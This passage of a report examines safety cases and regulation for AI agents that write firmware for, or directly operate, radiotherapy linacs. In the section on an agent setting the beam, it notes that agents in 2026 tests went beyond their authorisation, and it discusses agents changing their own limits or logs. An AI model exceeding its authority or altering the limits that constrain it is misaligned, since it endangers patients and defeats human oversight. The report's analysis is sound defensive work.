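The FDA can also approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected effects on benefit and risk. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

Such a plan might cover retraining a program that outlines organs on a scan, and set fixed limits on its errors. A coding agent could write some of the code for an approved change, but the manufacturer would have to test the change as the plan specified. A plan that let an agent make any change it considered an improvement would not describe the changes well enough for the FDA to assess them.

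The timeout would be a poor candidate for such a plan unless the manufacturer had already analysed a range of limits. If the manufacturer had shown that every value from 100 to 150 milliseconds was safe, a plan might allow it to choose within that range, but 250 milliseconds would still need a separate decision.

### An agent inside the device

An agent that sends commands to a linac, or drafts plans in a commercial planning system, may be device software. If so, its manufacturer has to define what the agent is for, analyse the risks, and verify and validate the finished product. A coding agent that the manufacturer uses only in-house does not have to meet these product requirements.

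A general-purpose language model inside a device would probably count as what IEC 62304 calls "software of unknown provenance". The term covers software that is already developed, generally available and not made for a medical device. The manufacturer must identify the exact version, state what it needs from the software and examine how its failures could cause harm. If a supplier can change the model remotely without notice, the manufacturer cannot reliably identify which version the device is using.

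Firmware that a coding agent writes for a particular device does not fit this definition, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ordinary development records by calling it software of unknown provenance. An existing library that the agent adds does fit, and an engineer must notice that it is there.

When an agent operates the device, the safety classification again assumes that the software will fail. The software is Class C if a wrong command could kill and nothing outside the agent would prevent the harm. The independent limits and interlocks that research laboratories recommend could lower the class, but only if they protect the patient from every dangerous command. For example, an interlock on the turntable would not stop an agent from delivering a valid beam for too long.

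Standards for AI inside devices are still incomplete. *Medical device software*, a page by the British standards body BSI, describes a draft second edition that would apply to health software that includes AI. The draft would not cover the quality of training data, the validation of behaviour that emerges from an AI system, or the validation of design tools. For design tools, it refers manufacturers to a separate technical report.

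Another draft, IEC 63450, covers testing of medical devices that use AI. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the draft's German public consultation as running from 24 July to 24 September 2026.

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an independent body, as a linac does. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, in addition to those under the Medical Device Regulation. Ordinary firmware does not become an AI system because an agent wrote it, so using a coding agent only in development would not by itself subject a manufacturer to these duties.

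### Whether the author of the code should matter

There is a strong argument for judging the process and the product without regard to who wrote the code. Manufacturers have long used contractors, libraries and code generators, and a wrong timeout is equally dangerous whichever of them it comes from. Human authorship alone does not make code safe, as the Therac-25 showed. A rule against agents would also be hard to enforce and could prevent manufacturers from using them to write more tests or find old faults.

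The opposing argument is that the rules were designed for work done at human speed. An agent can produce more changes than engineers can review, and its model can change between projects. It can also write a program that passes every test but that no employee understands, which makes it hard to investigate a strange dose reading that a clinic reports two years later. AECL's outside consultant had similar trouble with the Therac-25's code, although a person had written it.

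Documents are a particular weak point. When people wrote detailed designs and risk analyses by hand, a complete file was some evidence that someone had thought about the problem. An agent can fill in every required heading in a few minutes, including a plausible reason why 250 milliseconds is safe. An auditor who finds the records complete may therefore learn less than before about how carefully anyone did the work.

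Both arguments are compatible with the current rules, which allow agents and require manufacturers to evaluate tests and control risks. The rules do not limit how much code one engineer may approve in a day, so how well the rules work with agents depends largely on whether manufacturers leave enough time for review.

### Review load

Evidence on review load is thin, and little of it comes from medical devices. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) cites an analysis by Farrag that reports 91% longer review times with AI coding tools. The same analysis includes gains of 20% to 56% on well-defined tasks and a trial in which experienced developers became 19% slower. These figures are second-hand and come from ordinary software. Better agents may have changed how long code takes to write, but they do not necessarily make it faster for a person to understand.

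Faster coding could make a product worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose engineers write 100 changes a year, ten of them faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults. Two faults reach the tests. With an agent, the company makes 300 changes, and the share of faulty ones falls by half, to 5%. If the extra work reduces the reviewers' catch rate to 60%, six faults reach the tests instead of two.

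Kang proposes varying the amount of review according to the risk. The framework, designed mainly for banks, has three levels. For the most sensitive code, a person approves the approach before the agent writes anything and the result before release. For less critical code that still affects customers, a person approves only the release. Internal tools can go into use automatically, with monitoring afterwards.

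Kang estimates that this would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of agentic coding. The estimate comes from a productivity model, not from measurements at a company, and should not be applied to linacs. Most of the code that controls the beam would belong in the strictest level, so the savings would come mainly from other software.

The framework also allows a type of task to move to a lighter level after at least 20 consecutive releases without a problem, if it meets other conditions. Twenty clean releases are weak evidence, because if the releases were independent, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for an internal banking tool that staff can quickly restore, but not for dose-monitor software.

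Another of Kang's suggestions would suit device makers better. Kang proposes that companies record how long reviewers spend on each change and how often they ask for corrections. If reviews become very short and nobody rejects a change, approval may have become a habit, as pressing "P" did for Therac-25 operators.

### Matching coding rules in car software

Automated checks can reduce reviewers' work, but the results are easy to misread. In *Generation and Verification* (October 2026), Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues at Amazon and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO tested AI-written functions for AUMOVIO and compared them with 822 functions from real products.

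The researchers wrote programs that searched the code for patterns associated with good automotive software. The rules covered program structure and coding habits, such as checking that a memory address is valid before using it. The table gives the average number of violations per function for some of the models.

| Code | C, coding | C, structure | C++, coding | C++, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
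| Qwen3 32B with detailed prompts | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B trained on selected company code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with detailed prompts | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding from the models' better scores that they write better C than the engineers. A human engineer often leaves out a check because another part of the program has already made it, but the pattern search looks at one function at a time and counts the missing check as a violation. The models added such checks everywhere, which improved their scores but used memory and made timing harder to analyse.

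The models had another advantage because their prompts contained the rules that the researchers used for scoring, whereas the engineers had written their functions before the assistant existed. The models' low scores therefore partly reflect their ability to follow rules they had just received.

More importantly, Zinovyeva and colleagues did not compile the functions, test them or check whether they met their requirements. A timeout function for the linac could validate every address and handle every error code, and so score zero violations, but still use the wrong limit and overdose a patient. The researchers therefore call their results conformance with patterns and do not claim compliance with the industry's standards.

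The assistant had a separate tool for checking code, which developers could run themselves instead of waiting for the agent to decide a check was needed. In a two-week trial, nine developers used the assistant on their own projects. One said its code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. The checking tool was the most used, with four of ten votes against three for each of the other two tools, but the sample is too small to show a real preference.

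The tool's principle is still useful for medical software. A manufacturer should be able to run a check that does not depend on the agent's cooperation or on the model that wrote the code. The check can quickly reject careless work, while engineers spend their time on questions they cannot settle with a pattern search, such as whether 250 milliseconds is safe.

### How far the industry has gone

Embedded developers already use AI widely, but the available figures do not measure how much agent-written code is in medical devices. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports a survey by RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software. Of the respondents, 83% said they had put AI-generated code into production systems, and 93% expected to use more of it within two years. Security was the main worry for 53%, but 96% were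 confident that their existing tools could find weaknesses in the code.

The 83% figure is not an estimate of the share of medical devices that contain agent-written code. The survey covered several industries, including energy, vehicles and factories, and "AI-generated code" could mean anything from a few suggested lines that an engineer rewrote to a whole program written by an agent. Testing and validation were also more common uses of AI than code generation, at 28% against 19%.

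In March 2026 the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen interviewed Ethan Gibbs of Embedder, a ten-person company whose agent writes firmware, loads it onto a board and debugs it with instruments. The company says its users include people at Medtronic, a large maker of medical devices, but the article does not specify what they use the agent for or whether any of the code is in a product.

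Gibbs said some customers use the agent to build certified safety-critical software. When the magazine asked whether customers shipped code they had never looked at, he said no, and added that the company does not claim people can stop reading their code.

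## A safety case for an agent and a radiotherapy machine

A safety case explains why anyone should believe that a linac is safe. It states the manufacturer's claims about the machine and links each one to test results, calculations or other evidence that a critic can check. Device rules require a manufacturer to keep many records, but even a complete set does not by itself provide this explanation.

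### Claims, arguments and evidence

FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance on pumps that deliver drugs and other fluids to patients, is a useful medical precedent. Pumps had delivered too much or too little, failed to sound alarms and displayed software errors, and FDA believed that better design checks could have prevented many of the resulting injuries. The guidance is not binding and does not cover linacs, but it deals with a similar hazard, a machine that gives a patient more than the prescribed amount.

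A safety case in FDA's sense has three elements. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or of one of its parts. Evidence is information such as test data, analysis or expert opinion. An argument explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. For a linac's dose-monitor timeout, an invented example might look like this:

- **Claim:** the beam stops within 300 milliseconds of the last valid dose reading.
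- **Evidence:** 10,000 measurements on a test bench, the longest of which was 281 milliseconds.
- **Argument:** the test stopped the readings at every point in the software's checking cycle, so it included the slowest case.

Without the argument, the evidence would mean little, because all 10,000 measurements might have caught the fastest case.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists two further parts of an argument. A rebuttal describes circumstances in which the claim might be false, such as a processor that restarts while it is waiting for a reading. A qualifier states how probable or certain the claim is.

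A full safety case has layers of claims that become more specific towards the evidence. FDA recommends tracing every hazardous situation to at least one safeguard and verifying every safeguard in the final design. It also recommends a "confidence case", a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, because a manufacturer can control every hazard on its list and still harm a patient through one it missed. FDA's reviewers also compare the arguments with data from marketed devices, which can reveal flaws in a claim that looked convincing before release.

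FDA published its draft in April 2010. By August, the agency considered manufacturers' early attempts at writing such cases not particularly successful, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010).

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

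The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017) describes its failings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The military left the work entirely to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

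Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes another passage, which blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Therac-25's hours of use similarly reassured AECL. But a long operating record is evidence only about the conditions under which the machine operated, and by 2006 the Nimrods were older and flying more demanding missions.

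Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases as "paper safety". They were often far too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The people writing them often tried to show that the equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was right.

A language model could make most of these problems worse. It can produce a long, consistently numbered case in an afternoon, and if it is told to argue that a linac is safe, it will probably produce some argument for every claim. It might be more useful for reviewing a case for missing hazards and weak assumptions. Haddon-Cave, citing the safety researcher Tim Kelly, points out that projects often have people who can write a safety case but too few who can challenge one. The people who operate and repair the machine would still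 need to judge the model's objections.

Haddon-Cave also proposed the name "Risk Cases", because a case should argue that the risks are under control and show where they are not. He still considers the method invaluable, but others want better evidence for it. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* examines how researchers could establish whether and when safety cases work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* finds that the standard of practice remains mixed.

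### What a clean record can prove

A linac's safety case might claim that fewer than one treatment in a million ends in a massive overdose. After *n* independent treatments without one, the 95% upper bound on the probability per treatment is about 3/*n*, the same formula as for rare faults on a test bench.

The table assumes that a linac gives 30 treatments a day on 250 days a year, or 7,500 a year.

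| Claim, at 95% confidence | Experience needed without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under one in 1,000 treatments | 3,000 treatments | Five months on one linac |
| Under one in 100,000 treatments | 300,000 treatments | 40 years on one linac |
| Under one in a million treatments | 3 million treatments | 400 years on one linac, or one year on 400 |
| Under 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | About 3,400 years of continuous running |

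A fleet of 400 linacs could therefore provide the evidence for a rate of one in a million within a year, but only by using three million patient treatments as the test. The clinics would also have to recognise every overdose, which they did not do with the Therac-25. One overdose would raise the total needed to about 4.7 million treatments, assuming the manufacturer left the software unchanged. But the manufacturer would have to repair the fault, and any evidence it collected after that would be about a different program.

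One in a million is also not an especially strict target. A thousand linacs working at this pace would deliver 7.5 million treatments a year, and seven or eight of those patients could receive a massive overdose. At the much stricter rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same thousand machines would produce about one overdose every five years if each ran for 2,000 hours a year.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

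Repairing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for *t₀* hours without failure will run for another *t* hours is

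*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about a 10% chance of lasting a year of continuous use. Some faults cause errors far too rarely for any such test to reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

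### Replies that do not rely on more testing

These limits apply to testing a program from the outside, and engineers have other kinds of evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he accepts that measurement will not always be practical. He adds that engineers who follow a standard without trying to measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to stop claiming extremely low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. The two positions are compatible if a manufacturer measures what it can and does not extrapolate beyond it.

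**Proof.** A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including rare ones that tests would miss. For the Therac-25, it might have shown whether any sequence of edits could leave the X-ray current on with the turntable in the electron position. Proof also suits agent-written code fairly well, because if a small, trusted program checks each step, it matters much less whether a person or an agent found the proof. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, not to the physical machine. A proof that assumed the ion chambers always reported the true dose would not have protected the patients at Tyler.

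A manufacturer may have evidence from earlier projects in which the same agent and methods succeeded. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success in the next project at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, this is 21/22, or about 95%. The formula assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and in 1993 there was no convincing way to measure such similarity for software. An agent's record with light sensors and pump controllers would be weak evidence of how well it would do with dose monitors.

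Strong prior evidence can reduce the testing that a manufacturer needs, but that evidence has to supply most of the confidence in the system. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without a failure, but the testers can run it for only 1,000 hours. They essentially have to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

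Engineers can add a simple interlock that makes most failures of complicated software harmless, instead of proving that the software almost never fails. *Design for Validation* states the general principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot determine accurately. An interlock that is needed only when something else goes wrong may need a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 3,000 tests can support that claim. The manufacturer then has to show that the interlock and the software will not fail together.

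### An agent drafts code and people verify it

The three safety cases below are illustrations written for this report. No manufacturer has submitted them, and no regulator has accepted them. All three concern one hazard, a session in which a linac gives a patient more than twice the prescribed dose. The target is fewer than one such overdose in a million treatments. The cases assume that the original treatment plan is correct, because a wrong plan would need its own safety case.

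In the simplest design, an agent drafts changes to the software of an existing linac. Engineers review each change, and other people write its tests from the requirements without seeing the code.

**Top claim: the agent's changes do not make a massive overdose more likely than it was on the existing linac.**

| Supporting claim | Available evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know which hazards each change could affect | A risk analysis reviewed by people who operate and repair linacs | A hazard or requirement that everyone missed |
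| Reviewers understand each change | Review records; results with deliberately planted faults | Hurried approval of plausible code |
| Tests would expose a dangerous change | HIL tests with varied timing and failed sensors | Rare combinations of events |
| The existing interlocks still work | Tests that force each dangerous state | A change to a setting that an interlock also uses |

The most serious gap is in the reviewers' work. Suppose engineers plant 30 dangerous faults in the agent's drafts and the reviewers find all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the reviewers could still be missing up to 10% of such faults, or more if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones.

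Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 200 contains a dangerous fault, reviewers miss 10% of those faults, and the tests miss 20% of the faults that reviewers miss. One change in 10,000 would then release a dangerous fault. At 100 changes a year, that is about a 1% chance each year. A released fault stays on every machine until somebody finds it, so the interlocks still have to limit the harm.

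This gap weakens the case but doesn't defeat it. The manufacturer can keep its evidence about the unchanged parts of the linac, measure the reviewers' performance and limit their workload. The safety case should state the workload limit as a condition, because the 10% figure no longer applies if the agent doubles its output and nobody hires more reviewers.

### An agent writes and tests firmware behind an interlock

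In the next design, the agent writes the firmware that controls the beam and also tests it. People do not check every line. A separate circuit, which people designed without the agent, measures the beam and can cut its power.

**Top claim: if the firmware fails, the interlock stops the beam before the patient has received twice the prescribed dose.**

| Supporting claim | Available evidence | Gap |
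|---|---|---|
| The interlock works without the firmware | Circuit diagrams; tests with the firmware's processor stopped | A shared sensor, power supply or data link |
| It reacts in time | Measurements from the start of the fault until the beam is off | A sensor that saturates in a strong beam |
| It recognises every route to a massive overdose | Hazard analysis; tests that force each dangerous state | A normal beam that stays on too long |
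| It works when needed | 3,000 forced faults without a failure; regular checks in the clinic | Wear between checks; faults unlike those in the tests |
| The firmware rarely needs it | 30,000 simulated sessions without a dangerous command | Real sessions that differ from the simulated ones |

How quickly the interlock must react depends on the dose rate. On a linac that normally delivers 1,000 monitor units a minute, a hundredfold rise in dose rate at the end of a 2-gray session would give the patient a further 2 gray in 120 milliseconds. The interlock must therefore detect the fault and switch off the beam within that time. For a prescription of 0.86 gray, it would have only about 52 milliseconds.

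A normal beam that stays on too long is harder to detect, because the interlock needs the prescribed dose for comparison. If the firmware supplies that number, a single fault can corrupt both the delivered dose and the interlock's limit. The firmware might read 200 monitor units as 2,000, set the interlock's limit to 2,000 and deliver that amount. The top claim would then be false even if the interlock circuit worked perfectly. The interlock needs to receive the approved limit by a separate route, for example directly from the clinic's treatment database.

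If the manufacturer closes that gap, the numbers become manageable. The 30,000 simulated sessions support a claim that the firmware issues a dangerous command in fewer than one session in 10,000. The 3,000 forced faults support a claim that the interlock fails fewer than once in 1,000 times. If the two failures are independent, then

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

This is ten times better than the target and takes 33,000 tests instead of three million. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

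Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program that vote on each output. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, so the engineers might assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

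The interlock circuit's main advantage is its simplicity, which lets several people understand all of it. Building the interlock in hardware does not by itself guarantee independence or correctness. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a complex circuit can contain design faults just as complex software can.

Engineers can also use this simplicity in a more cautious calculation. They estimate the probability that the interlock contains any design fault, and assume that a faulty interlock would fail every time. If they put that probability at 1%, the bound becomes 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, which only just meets the target. The 1% is a judgement that a critic could dispute, and the calculation still needs a separate allowance for worn or broken parts.

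### One model as author, tester and reviewer

The interlock design would be much weaker if the same model also wrote the interlock's software and tests and reviewed them. Suppose the model's work rests on the false assumption that a dose monitor's reading always rises with the dose. The model could write firmware that treats a low reading as a low dose, an interlock that relies on the same reading, and a simulated monitor that never saturates. A second instance of the model might then review all three and find them consistent. FDA lists such common-cause failures among the hazard sources that pump manufacturers should consider.

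The best-known evidence about shared errors comes from an experiment with human programmers that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. The programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Butler and Finelli report that the researchers ran the versions on a million inputs, and that each version failed on average on about seven inputs in 10,000. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

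This could happen without the programmers copying from one another. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, and different people tend to make mistakes on the hard ones. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and that each of two programs fails only on hard inputs, and on 10% of those. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million. But on a hard input the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%, so both fail on one in 10,000 of all inputs, a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

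Knight and Leveson's experiment does not measure how often copies of a language model share errors. The copies probably share more errors than separate people do, because they have the same training and therefore the same gaps in their knowledge. Using another company's model may remove some of the shared errors but would not make a hard requirement easier. That remaining difficulty could help explain why a different company's model did not improve fault detection in Sion and April's experiment.

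A safety case can greatly understate risk if it assumes that tests and reviewers miss faults independently. Suppose tests miss ten of 100 dangerous faults, and a reviewer checking all 100 would also miss ten. If the errors were independent, about one fault would get past both. If the reviewer had the same blind spots as the tests, eight of the ten might. A manufacturer can measure the combined miss rate by planting faults and counting those that both checks miss, instead of multiplying the two separate rates.

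Separate checks still help. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, combining different versions improved reliability, though much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. For a linac, the most valuable way to vary the checks is probably by method, because a physical measurement of the beam, a proof and a test by an experienced physicist are likely to fail for different reasons.

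### An agent sets the beam during treatment

In the most ambitious design, an agent acts as operator. It examines new images while the patient lies on the couch, then adjusts the beam's shape and the number of monitor units. The linac keeps its independent interlock, and a therapist watches the session.

**Top claim: whatever the agent commands, the patient receives no more than twice the prescribed dose in a session.**

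| Supporting claim | Available evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commands outside the approved limits never reach the beam | Tests with extreme, incomplete and repeated commands | Limits that the agent can change |
| The agent chooses suitable settings within the limits | Replayed sessions; treatment of test objects | Too few trials; patients unlike those in the trials |
| The therapist can stop a bad treatment | Timed exercises with planted errors | Too little time or independent information |
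| The agent stays within its authority | Access controls; logs that the agent cannot alter | Routes that nobody thought to block |

In several tests during 2026, agents went beyond what people had authorised. The safety case should therefore assume that the agent may try any command available to it, and rely on limits enforced outside the agent.

With a sound interlock and limits taken from the original approved plan, the manufacturer could support the top claim much as in the previous design. But the claim is too narrow to justify treating anyone. An agent that delivered 1.9 times the prescribed dose in each of 35 sessions would never cross the limit, yet a patient prescribed 70 gray would receive 133. The control system also needs a much tighter limit for each session and another for the running total. Even then, the agent could aim the correct number of monitor units at the wrong tissue.

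If the agent may also replace the plan during the session, it sets its own limits, which defeats the top claim. A person, or a separate program that does not depend on the agent's calculations, must approve the new plan before the limits change.

The therapist cannot make up for these gaps alone, because a hundredfold dose rate would harm the patient before anyone could react. The therapist also needs a display of readings taken directly from the instruments, since a summary written by the agent might repeat the mistake that caused the overdose.

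A manufacturer would therefore need strong evidence that the agent chooses well within its limits, and such evidence is scarce. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested a language-model agent that planned a plant's recovery from faults. The agent had to find a permitted route from a fault to normal operation on 180 generated maps of possible plant states, each with four to 25 states. A checking program sent back any invalid plan. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time within five retries.

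By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, or one in 60, after 180 successes in 180 trials. On a linac that gives 30 treatments a day, this could mean a failure every two days. Newer models may do better, but 180 trials are too few to show it. The random maps also do not represent the faults of any particular machine, and a valid route on a map could still harm a patient.

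Vyas and Mercangöz's design has a useful safeguard, which passes control to a cautious fixed policy or a person if the agent finds no acceptable action within a set number of attempts. For a linac, the obvious fallback is to switch off the beam, since staff can usually complete the dose later. But repeated interruptions could leave a tumour undertreated, so the safety case would have to include a count of these stops and evidence that the clinic completes the treatments.

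A smaller role for an agent would be easier to justify on present evidence. The agent might propose an adjustment of a few per cent, which independent software recalculates and a clinician approves. The safety case would rest mainly on those checks and limits, and the manufacturer would have to show that the adjustment helps patients enough to justify the added risk.

### When the model changes

A new model affects the three designs differently. Firmware that an agent has already written does not change when the supplier updates the model, so the manufacturer's test results for that version and its evidence about the interlock remain valid. But the agent's record as a developer comes from the old model, and the new one will write the next change. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but also make some that reviewers have not learned to look for.

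If an agent sets the beam, its model is part of the machine in use. If a manufacturer had 100 linacs in clinics and the supplier replaced the model every six months, each version would take part in about 375,000 treatments before it was replaced. Even with no overdoses, those treatments would support a claim of only about one overdose in 125,000 treatments. Combining treatments from several versions would support a stronger claim, but only by assuming that all the versions fail at the same rate.

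Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem for software repairs. A repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the original it could be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. An updated model deserves at least as much caution, because a repair usually changes a few lines that an engineer can read, whereas an update may change the model's response to almost any input.

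The old evidence still has some value, because a manufacturer can replay past sessions and compare the new model's choices with the old model's. If the two differ in 200 of 100,000 sessions, clinicians can examine those 200 closely. Replay is quick and harmless, but it cannot show how a patient's later images would have changed after a different choice. It also covers only situations that have already occurred, and it would miss an error that both models make.

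Du and colleagues recommend similar discipline for research accelerators, where an agent may also learn from its own work. They would let an agent propose new memories or skills after an experiment, but these would take effect only after evaluation, expert review and approval. Each change would have a recorded version and a way to return to the old one. If a linac manufacturer returns to an earlier combination of model, harness, skills and limits, the evidence for that combination applies again, provided that the machine and the patients have not changed since.
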